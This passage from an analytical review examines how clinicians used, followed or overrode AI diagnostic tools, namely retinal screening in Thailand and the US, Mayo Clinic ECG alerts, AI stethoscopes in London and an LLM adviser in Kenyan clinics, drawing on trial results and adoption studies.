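|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system missed fewer cases than the specialists and raised false alarms at about the same rate. Only the difference in sensitivity, not in overall accuracy, was statistically significant. About four in five patients flagged for vision-threatening disease had it, so a nurse had much better reason to accept a flag than a GP using a similarly accurate test for a rare disease.

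In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred. These included patients with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of retinopathy, so the predictive value of 79% doesn't apply to all of them. A nurse who doubted a referral would have needed to know the reason for it.

Over-reading also changed the nurse's role. Nurses had previously made the first assessment and decided which photographs were urgent. Now the software read each photograph first and a specialist read it second, while the nurse took the photograph, explained the result and helped the patient act on it. A nurse who knew that a specialist would check the photograph had less need to voice disagreement with the AI, and might have accepted a doubtful negative result that she would otherwise have questioned. Nurses' behaviour under this arrangement is therefore a poor guide to what they would do without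 specialist review.

The accuracy results couldn't show whether nurses overrode the AI in the right cases, because they compared the AI's readings only with the specialists'. Testing that would have required recording each nurse's own reading before she saw the AI's.

Yuan and Lee (2022) noted in a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, that the graders in Thailand's ordinary programme are not retina specialists, so a cheaper version of the system that relied on them might be less accurate than the one in the study. They also called several supposed benefits, including better attendance after an immediate result, "implied but unproven".

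That caution was justified. Very few of the patients referred in the 2018–2020 study went to see a doctor, according to the registration of a follow-up trial, Veeva's *Implementation of an integrated system of artificial intelligence and referral tracking*. Whether the AI had been right made little practical difference to the patients who didn't go. The follow-up project added referral tracking to the AI, which seems sensible.

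*The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* covers a clinic elsewhere that used this type of software to help endocrinologists grade retinal photographs. The endocrinologists, who treat diabetes but had no retinal training, varied widely in how closely they agreed with the software, with kappa values from 0.17, not far above chance, to 0.65. The software's sensitivity and specificity were both around 90% for individual images, so those who agreed with it least were probably rejecting many correct results. After the clinic introduced the software, the monthly share of patients graded as having referable disease fell from 55% to 43%, and more grading was finished on time. The before-and-after design cannot show whether the fall came from fewer false alarms, more missed cases or a change in the patients.

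### The Thai system since 2022

Google has since announced, in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aimed to provide six million free screenings over ten years. The model had supported more than 600,000 screenings by then, and Google Research later put the total at over one million. These totals cover several countries and don't show how often staff followed the results or how many referred patients reached a specialist.

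A planned Thai study could provide some of this missing evidence. Rajavithi Hospital's *Expansion of integrated AI solution for diabetic retinopathy screening in Thailand* describes an implementation study of about 34,500 patients in all 13 health districts. It will measure efficiency, effectiveness, and patient and staff satisfaction, though satisfaction is closer to trust than to reliance.

### Autonomous screening in American primary care

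American clinics have gone further in removing human readers. Fortune (2024) reported on Tarzana Treatment Centers, an early adopter whose staff screen patients after little training and with no doctor present. One patient used to take a bus to an eye specialist, have his pupils dilated and wait a week for the result. He now gets the result in minutes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three AI systems for retinal screening. It cleared the first, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), based on a 2018 trial with 900 primary care patients. Retinal Physician reports that the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for retinopathy that was more than mild. At that sensitivity, it misses about one in eight patients with retinopathy this severe. In a fully autonomous service, nobody reads the photograph again, so the error goes unnoticed until the patient's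 next screening or until symptoms reveal it.

A clinic that buys a poor autonomous system has little chance of correcting its errors one patient at a time, so the choice of product matters a great deal. When researchers tested seven algorithms on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. In an English comparison of eight systems, the software wrongly flagged from 4% to 61% of screenings with no visible retinopathy, depending on the system. The veterans study kept the products anonymous, so a clinic couldn't use it to choose between them.

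### Adding specialist review

Researchers at Stanford evaluated a compromise between the autonomous and Thai arrangements. Patients had their retinas photographed in a primary care clinic, IDx-DR read the images, and retina specialists then reviewed the same images. Over two and a half years, the researchers compared the AI's readings with the specialists' and also evaluated a hybrid workflow in which experts assess the cases the AI flags as referable.

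A hybrid like this can correct only one kind of error. Suppose a clinic uses an AI as accurate as IDx-DR was in the 2018 trial and screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have more-than-mild retinopathy.

| | Has the disease | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI refers** | 174 | 74 |
| **AI clears** | 26 | 726 |

Specialists who review only the AI's referrals can spare some or all of the 74 healthy patients a needless trip. They never see the 26 patients whose disease the AI missed, so the hybrid can't have higher sensitivity than the AI alone. It will probably have lower sensitivity, because the specialists may also dismiss some of the 174 correct referrals.

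The Thai results suggest that the loss could be substantial. The specialist over-readers there caught 84.8% of vision-threatening disease. If the programme had referred only patients whom both the AI and the over-reader flagged, it could have caught no more than 84.8%, compared with 91.4% for the AI alone. This assumes that the over-readers would judge the images as they did in the study, but they might look harder at an image if they knew the AI had flagged it.

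Specialist review of referrals makes most sense where false alarms are common and appointments are scarce. To catch missed disease as well, someone has to review some of the negative results. An English evaluation described in Retinal Physician modelled a system in which human graders checked every positive result and a random 10% of the negatives. They would find only about a tenth of the missed cases this way, but the programme could use the sample to estimate the total number missed.

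### What remains for the clinic to decide

Even with a fully autonomous system, someone has to order the test. *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* describes how the University of Illinois prepared for such a service. Of nearly 1,500 patients with diabetes who visited its family medicine clinic in a year, 822 were overdue for eye screening. The planners observed the clinic and concluded that the service would depend on medical assistants, who bring patients in from the waiting room and would have to fit the photography around their other duties. If an assistant is too busy to take the photograph, the patient goes unscreened, and the AI's records don't show the missed screening.

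*AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) describes use of autonomous retinal screening as still modest, years after regulators first authorised it. An override rate would not reflect this low use, because it covers only cases in which the AI produced a result.

Staff must also decide what to do when a photograph fails. They can take another, use drops to widen the pupil, or send the patient to an eye clinic. Failures can be much rarer than they were in Thailand. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a primary care service that screened 93.6% of patients successfully and needed to dilate the pupils of only 1.6%. Retaking a picture takes a few minutes, so it's usually worth trying before a referral. But Thai nurses found it a burden when patients were waiting and a better picture was unlikely.

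The Illinois planners decided to treat an ungradable result much like an abnormal one. Patients with either result could book an examination at the same health system's eye department as they checked out of the clinic. This resembles the original Thai rule, but automatic referral is easier to defend in Illinois because the journey is short.

Booking at checkout was meant to address the weakest part of the existing service, which was that patients had to make the eye appointment themselves after leaving the clinic. The family medicine clinic had referred 323 patients for diabetes-related eye examinations in a year, and the planners estimated that about 160 would schedule one and 130 would complete it. In another primary care clinic, 55% of patients with referable results attended follow-up within a year of the clinic introducing AI screening, up from a historical rate of 19%. The two rates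 came from separate studies, and the planners were rightly unsure that the AI alone explained the increase.

Randomised trials give stronger evidence that a prompt result helps. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes ACCESS, an American trial in young people with diabetes. All of those offered autonomous AI at their diabetes visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral and education. The AI test was itself the examination and patients were already in the clinic, which makes the 100% figure less surprising. Among those whose AI result was abnormal, 64% went on to see an eye-care provider. In the comparison group, 22% did so, but they were responding to a routine referral rather than to an abnormal result.

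A trial in Rwanda made a closer comparison by giving some patients an AI-supported referral result immediately and others a human grader's result later. Among the patients referred, 51.5% of those who got the immediate result attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who got the delayed one.

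## Heart-failure alerts from ECGs at the Mayo Clinic

In retinal programmes, many patients did not go on to the eye clinic after the AI's result. At the Mayo Clinic, the result went to the patient's own primary care clinician, who had to decide whether to order a heart scan. Mayo researchers also ran the AI on ECGs from patients whose clinicians never saw its results, so we know roughly how often clinicians would have ordered the scan without them.

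Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and the trial counted 50% or less as low. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.4% to 2.2% of people have an ejection fraction below 40% without any symptoms of heart failure. Drugs given at this stage can delay symptoms and reduce deaths. An echocardiogram measures ejection fraction directly, but the paper prices it at $1,801, compared with $50 for an ECG.

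### From the ECG to the alert

The Mayo AI is a neural network that takes in the whole ECG recording. Its developers trained it on ECGs paired with echocardiograms, and it learned which ECG patterns went with a low ejection fraction. Older ECG software measures features that people have chosen, such as the interval between two parts of the heartbeat, and applies fixed rules to them.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to work out what such models detect. The predictions depend mostly on the parts of the trace that show the main chambers activating and recovering. In one study, researchers extracted six recognisable warning signs from a model and taught them to cardiologists, whose accuracy in reading ECGs rose from 63% to 74%. If cardiologists needed lessons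 to see these signs, a primary care clinician could hardly check an alert by looking at the ECG. The clinician could still add knowledge of the patient.

Mayo developed the AI's report over four months, and practising clinicians tested the drafts (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019, *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*). A negative report called for no action. A positive one suggested considering an echocardiogram, and only positive results triggered an email. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for rejecting it received follow-up emails, which *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) describes as weekly.

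Asking for a reason was a good idea because it could distinguish a considered override from an unread message, but it worked less well in practice. Clinicians told Barry and colleagues that the reminders were irritating and left them unsure which alerts they had already dealt with. They rarely opened the full report, which was in the patient's electronic record, while the alert was in their email.

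### The EAGLE trial

The trial, called EAGLE, randomised 120 primary care teams from 45 clinics or hospitals to receive the AI's results or provide usual care. It covered 22,641 adults with no known heart failure who had an ECG during routine care. The teams included 358 clinicians, with 181 in the alert group and 177 in usual care, according to the trial paper, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* incorrectly gives the total as 348.

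The table combines the trial's results with counts from Thao and colleagues. "Diagnosed" means a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days.

| | Clinicians received AI results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| Diagnosed | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Had an echocardiogram | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| **Patients the AI flagged** | 692 | 664 |
| Diagnosed | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
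| **Patients the AI cleared** | 10,881 | 10,404 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 17.3% | 17.0% |

The odds ratio for a diagnosis was 1.32 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.61), so the true effect could be anywhere from almost no increase in the odds to a 61% increase. In absolute terms, the AI led to about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

About half of the positive alerts were followed by a scan. But 38% of flagged patients in usual care also got a scan, though their clinicians didn't know the AI had flagged them. The alerts therefore led to a scan for only about 11 or 12 more of every 100 flagged patients, even with reminders. Some of the alerts that weren't followed by a scan may not have been overrides, because the clinician may never have read the email.

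Overall use of echocardiograms was similar in the two groups mainly because the AI flagged only 6% of patients. Clinicians didn't offset the extra scans by ordering fewer for patients the AI had cleared. In the alert group, cleared patients received 1,879 of the 2,222 scans, and only 24 of those 1,879 showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Clinicians presumably ordered many of them for other reasons, such as checking a heart valve. They also got no email about negative results, so they may not have known that the AI had cleared a patient.

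### Did clinicians scan the right patients?

If all the diagnoses came from echocardiograms, about 39% of flagged patients' scans in the alert group showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 38% in usual care. Thao and colleagues used a stricter ejection fraction limit of 40% and also found nearly equal yields, at 22% to 23%.

Clinicians who received alerts scanned more of their flagged patients than clinicians in usual care did. If those in usual care had already been picking out most of the patients with disease, the extra scans should have found less of it. The alerts led to about 80 more scans and 35 more diagnoses than usual care, a yield of roughly 44%. These numbers are small, but they suggest that clinicians in usual care were missing many patients worth scanning.

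The outpatient results are less favorable for the alerts. Clinicians scanned 49% of flagged outpatients in the alert group and 31% in usual care, a bigger difference than in the trial as a whole. With alerts, 20% of scans found an ejection fraction of 40% or less, compared with 22% without, which implies that only about 16% of the extra scans did. So clinicians' own choice of whom to scan may have had some value in outpatients, although a scan that finds disease one time in six still seems worth doing.

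Neither comparison establishes how many of the 349 unscanned patients in the alert group had disease.

### Variation between clinicians

*Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) compared 165 clinicians in the alert group by how often they followed alerts. It defined adoption as ordering an echocardiogram after a positive result. AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF* gives the time limit as three months. The 41 "high adopters" ordered the scan at least 64.3% of the time it was recommended, a cut-off reported by Cardiovascular Business. These clinicians diagnosed low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for the 124 low adopters.

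The reported odds ratio is 1.62, with a 95% interval from 1.21 to 2.17. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 2.5, so Rushlow and colleagues presumably adjusted for differences between the groups. If so, some of the doubling came from those differences rather than from adoption.

High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, and more often worked in family medicine than in internal medicine. They also tended to have less complex patients. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool are more likely to diagnose left* reports that age, gender, years of experience and number of patients didn't predict adoption. High adopters may have had fewer good reasons to reject an alert because their patients had fewer other illnesses. This explanation is simpler than lower skill, which is suggested by Mayo's description of them as "less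 experienced in dealing with complex patients".

The Mayo Clinic reports wide variation in adoption, but some of it was probably due to chance. The 165 clinicians had 692 flagged patients, or about four each on average. If every clinician had four alerts and a 50% chance of ordering a scan after each one, about 31% of them would order at least three scans and pass the 64.3% cut-off by chance. In the study, 25% passed it. The differences in profession and specialty suggest that chance wasn't the whole explanation, but four alerts are far too few to classify an individual clinician as following or resisting AI.

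### Does high adoption mean good calibration?

A clinician who scanned every flagged patient would have the highest possible adoption rate and find the most disease, without judging any of the alerts. Finding more disease is therefore weak evidence that clinicians accept correct alerts and override incorrect ones.

The number of scans explains only part of the difference in diagnoses between high and low adopters. AuntMinnie quotes Rushlow and colleagues as saying that high adopters ordered 35% more echocardiograms in flagged patients but diagnosed twice as many, or about 50% more diagnoses per scan. High adopters scanned patients with negative AI results no more often than low adopters did, so they weren't simply more inclined to order echocardiograms in general.

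High adopters may have been better at choosing which alerts to follow. They may also have had more flagged patients who were breathless or had swollen legs. Such patients would probably have had a scan even without the alert, and the scan would often have found disease. Their clinicians would count as high adopters with a high yield even if they had ignored every email. Each clinician had about four alerts, so one or two such patients could change which group a clinician was in. Comparing how sick the flagged patients were in each group would help to separate these explanations.

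### Why clinicians rejected alerts

Barry and colleagues held seven focus groups and five individual interviews with clinicians from ten teams, the five that had followed the alerts most and the five that had followed them least. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew whether a team was among the highest or lowest adopters. The researchers found no prominent differences between the themes that high-adopting and low-adopting teams raised. If attitudes to AI had caused most of the variation in adoption, some difference should have appeared. However, the sample was small, at 29 people, and they were recalling their decisions afterwards.

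Several of the clinicians' reasons for rejecting alerts involved information the AI didn't have. Some patients already had a heart condition, and others had more urgent needs, such as cancer treatment. Many of these overrides may have been sensible, as with the patient who had end-stage liver failure. Clinicians were also unsure when to repeat an echocardiogram. The alert offered no clear guidance on this, so a wrong decision would be partly due to a flaw in the tool.

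Responsibility was another problem. The alert went to the primary care clinician even if someone in the emergency department had ordered the ECG. Some clinicians received alerts about patients who were already being prepared for surgery or under a cardiologist's care, and felt they had to choose between ignoring the alert and telling a colleague what the colleague already knew. If the cardiologist then ordered an echocardiogram, the trial's figures would include the alert among those followed by an echocardiogram, whatever the primary care clinician had done.

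Other reasons look more like under-reliance. One clinician wanted to examine patients in person and said of the alerts, "if something just got triggered, I don't care." But the AI was meant to find people whose disease had not yet caused symptoms. A few clinicians doubted that finding low ejection fraction before symptoms would help patients. Barry and colleagues thought these clinicians might not know the evidence on treatment.

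Clinicians also worried that extra scans would make patients with more urgent needs wait longer, and that insurance might not cover them. Telling the patient could also be awkward, and one clinician imagined a patient asking, "how could you miss this?" But others welcomed the help, and one said of a diagnosis, "I woulda missed it".

### Cost

In an analysis planned after the trial, Thao and colleagues estimated that the AI programme would cost an extra $386 per patient over a lifetime and add 0.014 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. That is $27,858 per QALY, below the $100,000 they considered acceptable. For outpatients, the cost was $1,651 per QALY.

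A clinician deciding whether to follow an alert might prefer a simpler calculation. Each echocardiogram costs $1,801, and about 23% of them find an ejection fraction of 40% or less, so finding one such patient costs roughly $8,000 in scans. That seems reasonable for a treatable condition.

The lifetime figures come from a model, because the trial measured diagnoses for only 90 days. For the model, Thao and colleagues assumed that 34% of flagged patients who never had a scan had a low ejection fraction, based on earlier validation studies. Only 22% to 23% of the flagged patients who did have a scan met the same definition. Together, these figures would mean that clinicians had scanned the patients less likely to have the condition, which is hard to believe.

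### Later evidence

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of EAGLE with those of two other trials, one in Taiwanese hospital patients and one in pregnant and postpartum women in Nigeria. Across 37,467 participants, the AI increased new diagnoses by 36% (95% interval 12% to 64%). Clinics would need to screen about 204 people to find one extra case. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The lower rating seems right for primary care, because only EAGLE tested the AI there.

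The meta-analysis also understates the AI's positive predictive value among scanned patients in EAGLE, giving it as about 19.5% when it was about 39%. The lower figure is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, including the half who had no scan. A clinician relying on the meta-analysis would therefore think an echocardiogram half as likely to find disease as it was.

Doctors in the Taiwanese trial responded to the alerts differently. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that they consulted a cardiologist for 29.3% of high-risk patients, compared with 23.5% without alerts. They did not order more echocardiograms overall, but Bollmann and colleagues report that the yield in flagged patients rose from 20.2% to 34.2%. This is stronger evidence of better selection of patients for echocardiography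 than EAGLE provides, since the yield there hardly changed. The result may not apply in primary care clinics, where cardiologists are harder to consult.

In both trials, about half of flagged patients had no further workup. Neither trial was designed to test whether the alerts prevented hospital admissions or deaths, so the harm done by rejecting a correct alert remains uncertain.

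## AI stethoscopes in British general practice

Unlike the AI at the Mayo Clinic, which ran automatically and sent clinicians alerts, an AI stethoscope gives a result only after a clinician makes a recording. Clinicians can therefore reject it without seeing what it would have shown. TRICORDER, a large trial in London general practices, measured how much clinicians used the device and whether practices that had it diagnosed more heart disease.

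### The device and the trial

The stethoscope, an Eko DUO, works like an ordinary one but also contains electrodes and a microphone. The clinician holds it to the upper left side of the breastbone for 15 seconds while it records a simple ECG and the heart sounds. An app on the clinician's own phone sends the recording to the cloud. Three algorithms there test for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and heart valve disease, and each returns a yes or no.

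Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, tested the ejection-fraction algorithm on 1,050 people attending for an echocardiogram. With recordings from the one chest position that TRICORDER's clinicians learned to use, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 69.5%. The better-known figures of 91% and 80%, which Imperial College London quoted when it announced the trial, match a statistical model that combined recordings from two positions.

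The researchers randomised 205 practices with about 1.55 million registered patients, giving the stethoscope to 96 while the other 109 carried on as usual. According to the TRICORDER protocol, each practice with the device got one training session, during which staff installed the app and paired their phones with the stethoscopes. Local health service leaders had also agreed a guideline on how to act on the results. Clinicians could use the device as much or as little as they liked. The researchers acknowledged in the protocol that not requiring use might limit it, but they wanted to find out what happens when practices just have the device available.

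### Two sets of results

The 2026 Lancet paper *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* reports that 972 users made 12,725 examinations over 12 months, or about 13 each. The table compares rates of new diagnoses with and without the stethoscope, so a ratio above 1 means a higher rate with the stethoscope. The per-protocol ratios come from StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), and the intention-to-treat findings for atrial fibrillation and valve disease come from Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*.

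| | Intention to treat | Per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Patients compared | Everyone registered at the 96 practices and at the 109 | Patients examined with the device and similar patients at control practices |
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant difference | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant difference | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

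The share of heart failure cases diagnosed in the community, rather than after a hospital admission, was also no higher in the practices with the stethoscope. The trial was large enough to detect a worthwhile effect. It was designed to detect a rise from 0.62 to 0.79 diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year, and the confidence interval rules out an increase in heart failure diagnoses of more than about 2%.

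The researchers first presented the more favourable per-protocol results, at a conference in August 2025, and newspapers reported that the device doubled diagnoses of heart failure. The intention-to-treat result followed in January 2026. Eko Health, the manufacturer, still emphasised the per-protocol increases in its announcement, *TRICORDER study in The Lancet*.

### Why the analyses disagree

The intention-to-treat analysis counts every registered patient, whether or not they were examined with the device. Even if each of the 12,725 examinations was of a different patient, they covered only 1.8% of the 701,933 people registered at the 96 practices. Any benefit to those patients is averaged with the other 98%, who could not have benefited directly. But counting everyone keeps the comparison fair, because practices received the stethoscope at random and the two groups of patients should therefore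 have been similar at the start.

The per-protocol analysis includes only patients who had the examination, which avoids the averaging. But clinicians chose those patients rather than selecting them at random. The patients examined were older than other patients and more likely to have high blood pressure and kidney disease, according to a reader's comment on StatsChat that quotes the Lancet paper. The researchers tried to correct for such differences by selecting similar patients from the control practices. But they could match patients only on characteristics in the medical record, which often omits a GP's hunch that something is wrong with a patient's heart.

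An invented example shows how much a GP's suspicion could matter. Suppose the device does nothing, and GPs suspect heart failure in 10% of older patients. Within a year, 8% of the patients they suspect are diagnosed with it, compared with 1% of the rest. GPs use the new stethoscope more often when they are suspicious, so they suspect heart failure in 400 of every 1,000 patients they examine with it. The matched patients have the same ages and illnesses, but GPs suspect heart failure in only the usual 100 of every 1,000.

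| | Suspected | Not suspected | Diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 examined patients** | 400 (32 diagnosed) | 600 (6 diagnosed) | 38 |
| **1,000 matched patients** | 100 (8 diagnosed) | 900 (9 diagnosed) | 17 |

A useless device would produce a ratio of 38 to 17, or about 2.2. Something similar could have happened with atrial fibrillation, since a GP who feels an irregular pulse has good reason to use a stethoscope that records an ECG.

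Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, wrote on StatsChat that once the analysis depends on who had the examination, "we no longer really have randomised evidence on that question". He added that the researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to the data they needed. The matched patients had seen a clinician in person at least once, but not necessarily for an examination with any kind of stethoscope. Lumley accepted that the device might still have a real benefit, and he gave the researchers and the journal credit for putting the intention-to-treat result first.

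The researchers think the benefit is real and that low use diluted it. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, quotes Patrik Bachtiger, one of the trial's leaders, as saying that such tools can support earlier detection "but only if they are used". It is possible to check roughly whether dilution is enough to explain the result. If *R* is the true effect on examined patients, and *f* is the share of the practices' heart failure diagnoses that would have occurred among those patients anyway, then

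$$\text{Ratio across all patients} = 1 + f \times (R - 1)$$

If the examined patients had only average risk, *f* would be 1.8%, and an *R* of 2.33 would give a ratio of 1.02 across all patients, which the trial could easily have missed. But these patients were older and often had breathlessness, tiredness or swollen legs. At three times the average risk the ratio would be 1.07, and at five times it would be 1.12. Both are well above 1.02, the upper limit of the trial's interval.

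This calculation somewhat overstates the expected increase, because patients examined late in the year had little time to receive a diagnosis and some may have been examined more than once. Halving the expected increase to allow for this would still give a ratio of 1.06 at five times the average risk. A true effect near the bottom of the per-protocol interval, an increase of 28%, would fit much better, since it would raise the overall ratio by only 1% to 3%. Low use could therefore well have hidden a modest benefit, but it is unlikely to have hidden a doubling.

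### How use fell

The British Heart Foundation reported that 70% of practices had stopped using the AI stethoscope or cut back, but the share may have been higher by the end of the year. ICT&health's *AI-stethoscoop werkt, maar heeft weinig invloed op praktijk*, written after the Lancet paper appeared, reports that 40% had stopped completely and another 40% used it little. The two reports may define infrequent use differently.

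Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that five practices made 34% of all recordings and that one of them made nearly a fifth. The trial protocol treated an average below five recordings per practice per month as a reason to consider stepping in, for example with more training. Over the whole year, a few enthusiastic practices kept the average at about 11, above that threshold, while many others were giving up. A median would have been a better warning sign because it is less affected by a few heavy users.

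Clinicians mostly blamed the way the device fitted into their work. ICT&health reports that 61% named poor integration as an important barrier. They had to type the AI's result into the patient's record and arrange any follow-up to a positive result themselves. According to Pillay, some also found it frustrating to get a clean signal. In Bachtiger and colleagues' earlier study, about 7% of recordings from the best position weren't good enough for the AI to read, even though specially trained operators made them with patients lying down. Asked what would increase use, clinicians ranked a connection to the patient record above payment.

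Pillay contrasts this with the Mayo Clinic's EAGLE trial, where the AI was built into the ECG system and had "near-complete uptake". That describes how often the AI was run, but only about half of the patients it flagged went on to have a heart scan. When the AI runs automatically, clinicians cannot skip it, but they can still reject its result.

### What the flags were worth

About two-thirds of the heart-failure flags were false alarms. With the single-position accuracy from 2022, a third of the flags would be right only if about 15% of examined patients had a low ejection fraction. That seems too high for general practice, because the figure was only 10% in Bachtiger and colleagues' study, whose patients had already been sent for a heart scan.

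The algorithm may have performed differently in the trial, where the reader who commented on StatsChat puts its sensitivity at 20% to 40% and its specificity above 90%. That would mean fewer false alarms than the 2022 figures imply but many more missed cases, and a GP who was reassured by a breathless patient's negative result would often be wrong. The reader couldn't find out how the researchers determined which patients had heart failure. If they counted every type, the sensitivity would look low partly because the algorithm is designed to find only the type with a weak pumping action.

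Some false alarms for heart failure may also be useful. *Evaluation of the DAMSUN-HF trial*, a commentary on a separate trial of an AI stethoscope, lists their common causes as an ejection fraction slightly above the cut-off, atrial fibrillation and faults in the heart's electrical conduction. A GP might want to know about any of these.

Evidence on valve disease is more encouraging but limited. Hinze describes a study of 357 patients aged 50 or over, with only 13 cases of significant valve disease. An AI stethoscope detected 12 of them (92.3%) and an ordinary stethoscope detected 6 (46.2%). The AI also raised about 45 false alarms, compared with 15 for the ordinary stethoscope. Trained study coordinators operated the AI device, so the study is weak evidence of what busy GPs would achieve with it.

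### Distrust, inconvenience or a sound judgement

A clinician who stops using an AI stethoscope in effect rejects all of its future results, both right and wrong, so stopping makes sense only if the results as a whole aren't worth the effort of getting them.

AI stethoscopes arguably add little when a British GP already suspects heart failure. The GP is supposed to order a natriuretic peptide blood test for such a patient. A positive result from the stethoscope doesn't change that, and a negative one isn't reliable enough to cancel the test. Researchers say the stethoscope is for patients with symptoms of suspected heart problems, but it adds most when the GP hasn't thought of heart failure, which is also when the GP is least likely to use it.

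The argument against is that an examination takes little effort. Suppose recording and typing up a result adds two minutes, and that examined patients have five times the average risk, or roughly 10 diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year. If the per-protocol ratio of 2.33 were correct, 1,000 examinations would produce about 13 extra diagnoses, or one for every two and a half hours of work. That would be an excellent use of time, since the protocol estimates that diagnosing a patient in the community saves £2,500. If the true increase were 28%, each extra diagnosis would take about 12 hours, and the benefit would be much less clear after including the cost of testing the false alarms.

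Clinicians couldn't have judged the tool's benefit or accuracy from their own patients. Even with the larger effect, someone making 13 examinations a year would find one extra case about every six years, and 13 examinations are far too few to learn a tool's accuracy. Under the protocol, practices would receive a report every six months with the number of positive results and the share of those patients who were referred or treated, but not the share of positive results that proved correct. Even if stopping was the right decision, most clinicians probably stopped because the tool was inconvenient rather than because they had judged the AI.

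Clinicians' stated reasons suggest inconvenience more than distrust, but people find time for awkward tools they value, so complaints about extra steps may also be a polite way of saying the device is unhelpful. The protocol included plans for data that could help separate these explanations, including a log of clinicians who refused to install the app, a usability questionnaire, possible interviews with high and low users, and links between the AI's results and patients' records. If distrust was the cause, clinicians should have cut their use more after a flag proved false than after one was confirmed, and some would have kept recording but ignored the results. If inconvenience was the cause, use should have dropped most after failed recordings and in the busiest clinics. If clinicians thought the device had little value, they would have saved it for doubtful cases and ordered blood tests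 as readily as before.

The most informative next step would be to connect the stethoscope to the patient record in a random half of practices, since the protocol already lists integration as a possible remedy for low use. If use recovered and heart failure diagnoses rose, the inconvenience of the device had been leaving patients undiagnosed. If diagnoses stayed flat even though use recovered, the practices that stopped using the device had lost very little.

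## An AI adviser used on request in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Like the AI stethoscope, it gave a result only when a clinician chose to use it. It was far less specialised, though, and commented on whatever the clinician had written about a patient, whether about a child's cough or an adult's diabetes.

Penda is a social enterprise with 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County. The clinics are open day and night, with laboratories and pharmacies on site, and receive over 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see one of Penda's roughly 100 clinical officers, who can legally diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda had already tried simpler software, which used decision trees to remind clinicians what the guidelines recommend for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from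 the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other concurrent quality work. But primary care clinicians see many conditions that the decision trees didn't cover.

To use AI Consult, the clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record. The clinician could request a full consultation of several paragraphs, a one-paragraph summary, a treatment plan or, from September 2024, feedback on the notes. The software sent the details of the visit, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. The response appeared in a text box, and the clinician was free to ignore it. Penda had included some local context in the model's instructions but had not trained the model on Kenyan patients or linked it to Kenyan guidelines.

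### Rising use and near-universal approval

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers all 258,106 visits to Penda's clinics between February and the start of October 2024. Clinicians used AI Consult in 56,050 of them, or 21.7%. Monthly use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the eight months. Korom and colleagues report a higher figure, about 60%, perhaps because they left out visits for services such as laboratory tests, where clinicians rarely used the tool.

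Use of the adviser varied widely between clinics. By September it had reached 81% of consultations at one clinic but only 41% at another, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The clinics had the same employer and software, so local habits and encouragement from colleagues may have mattered as much as the quality of the advice.

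Clinicians could rate each response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 31% of responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive (roughly 23,000 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down).

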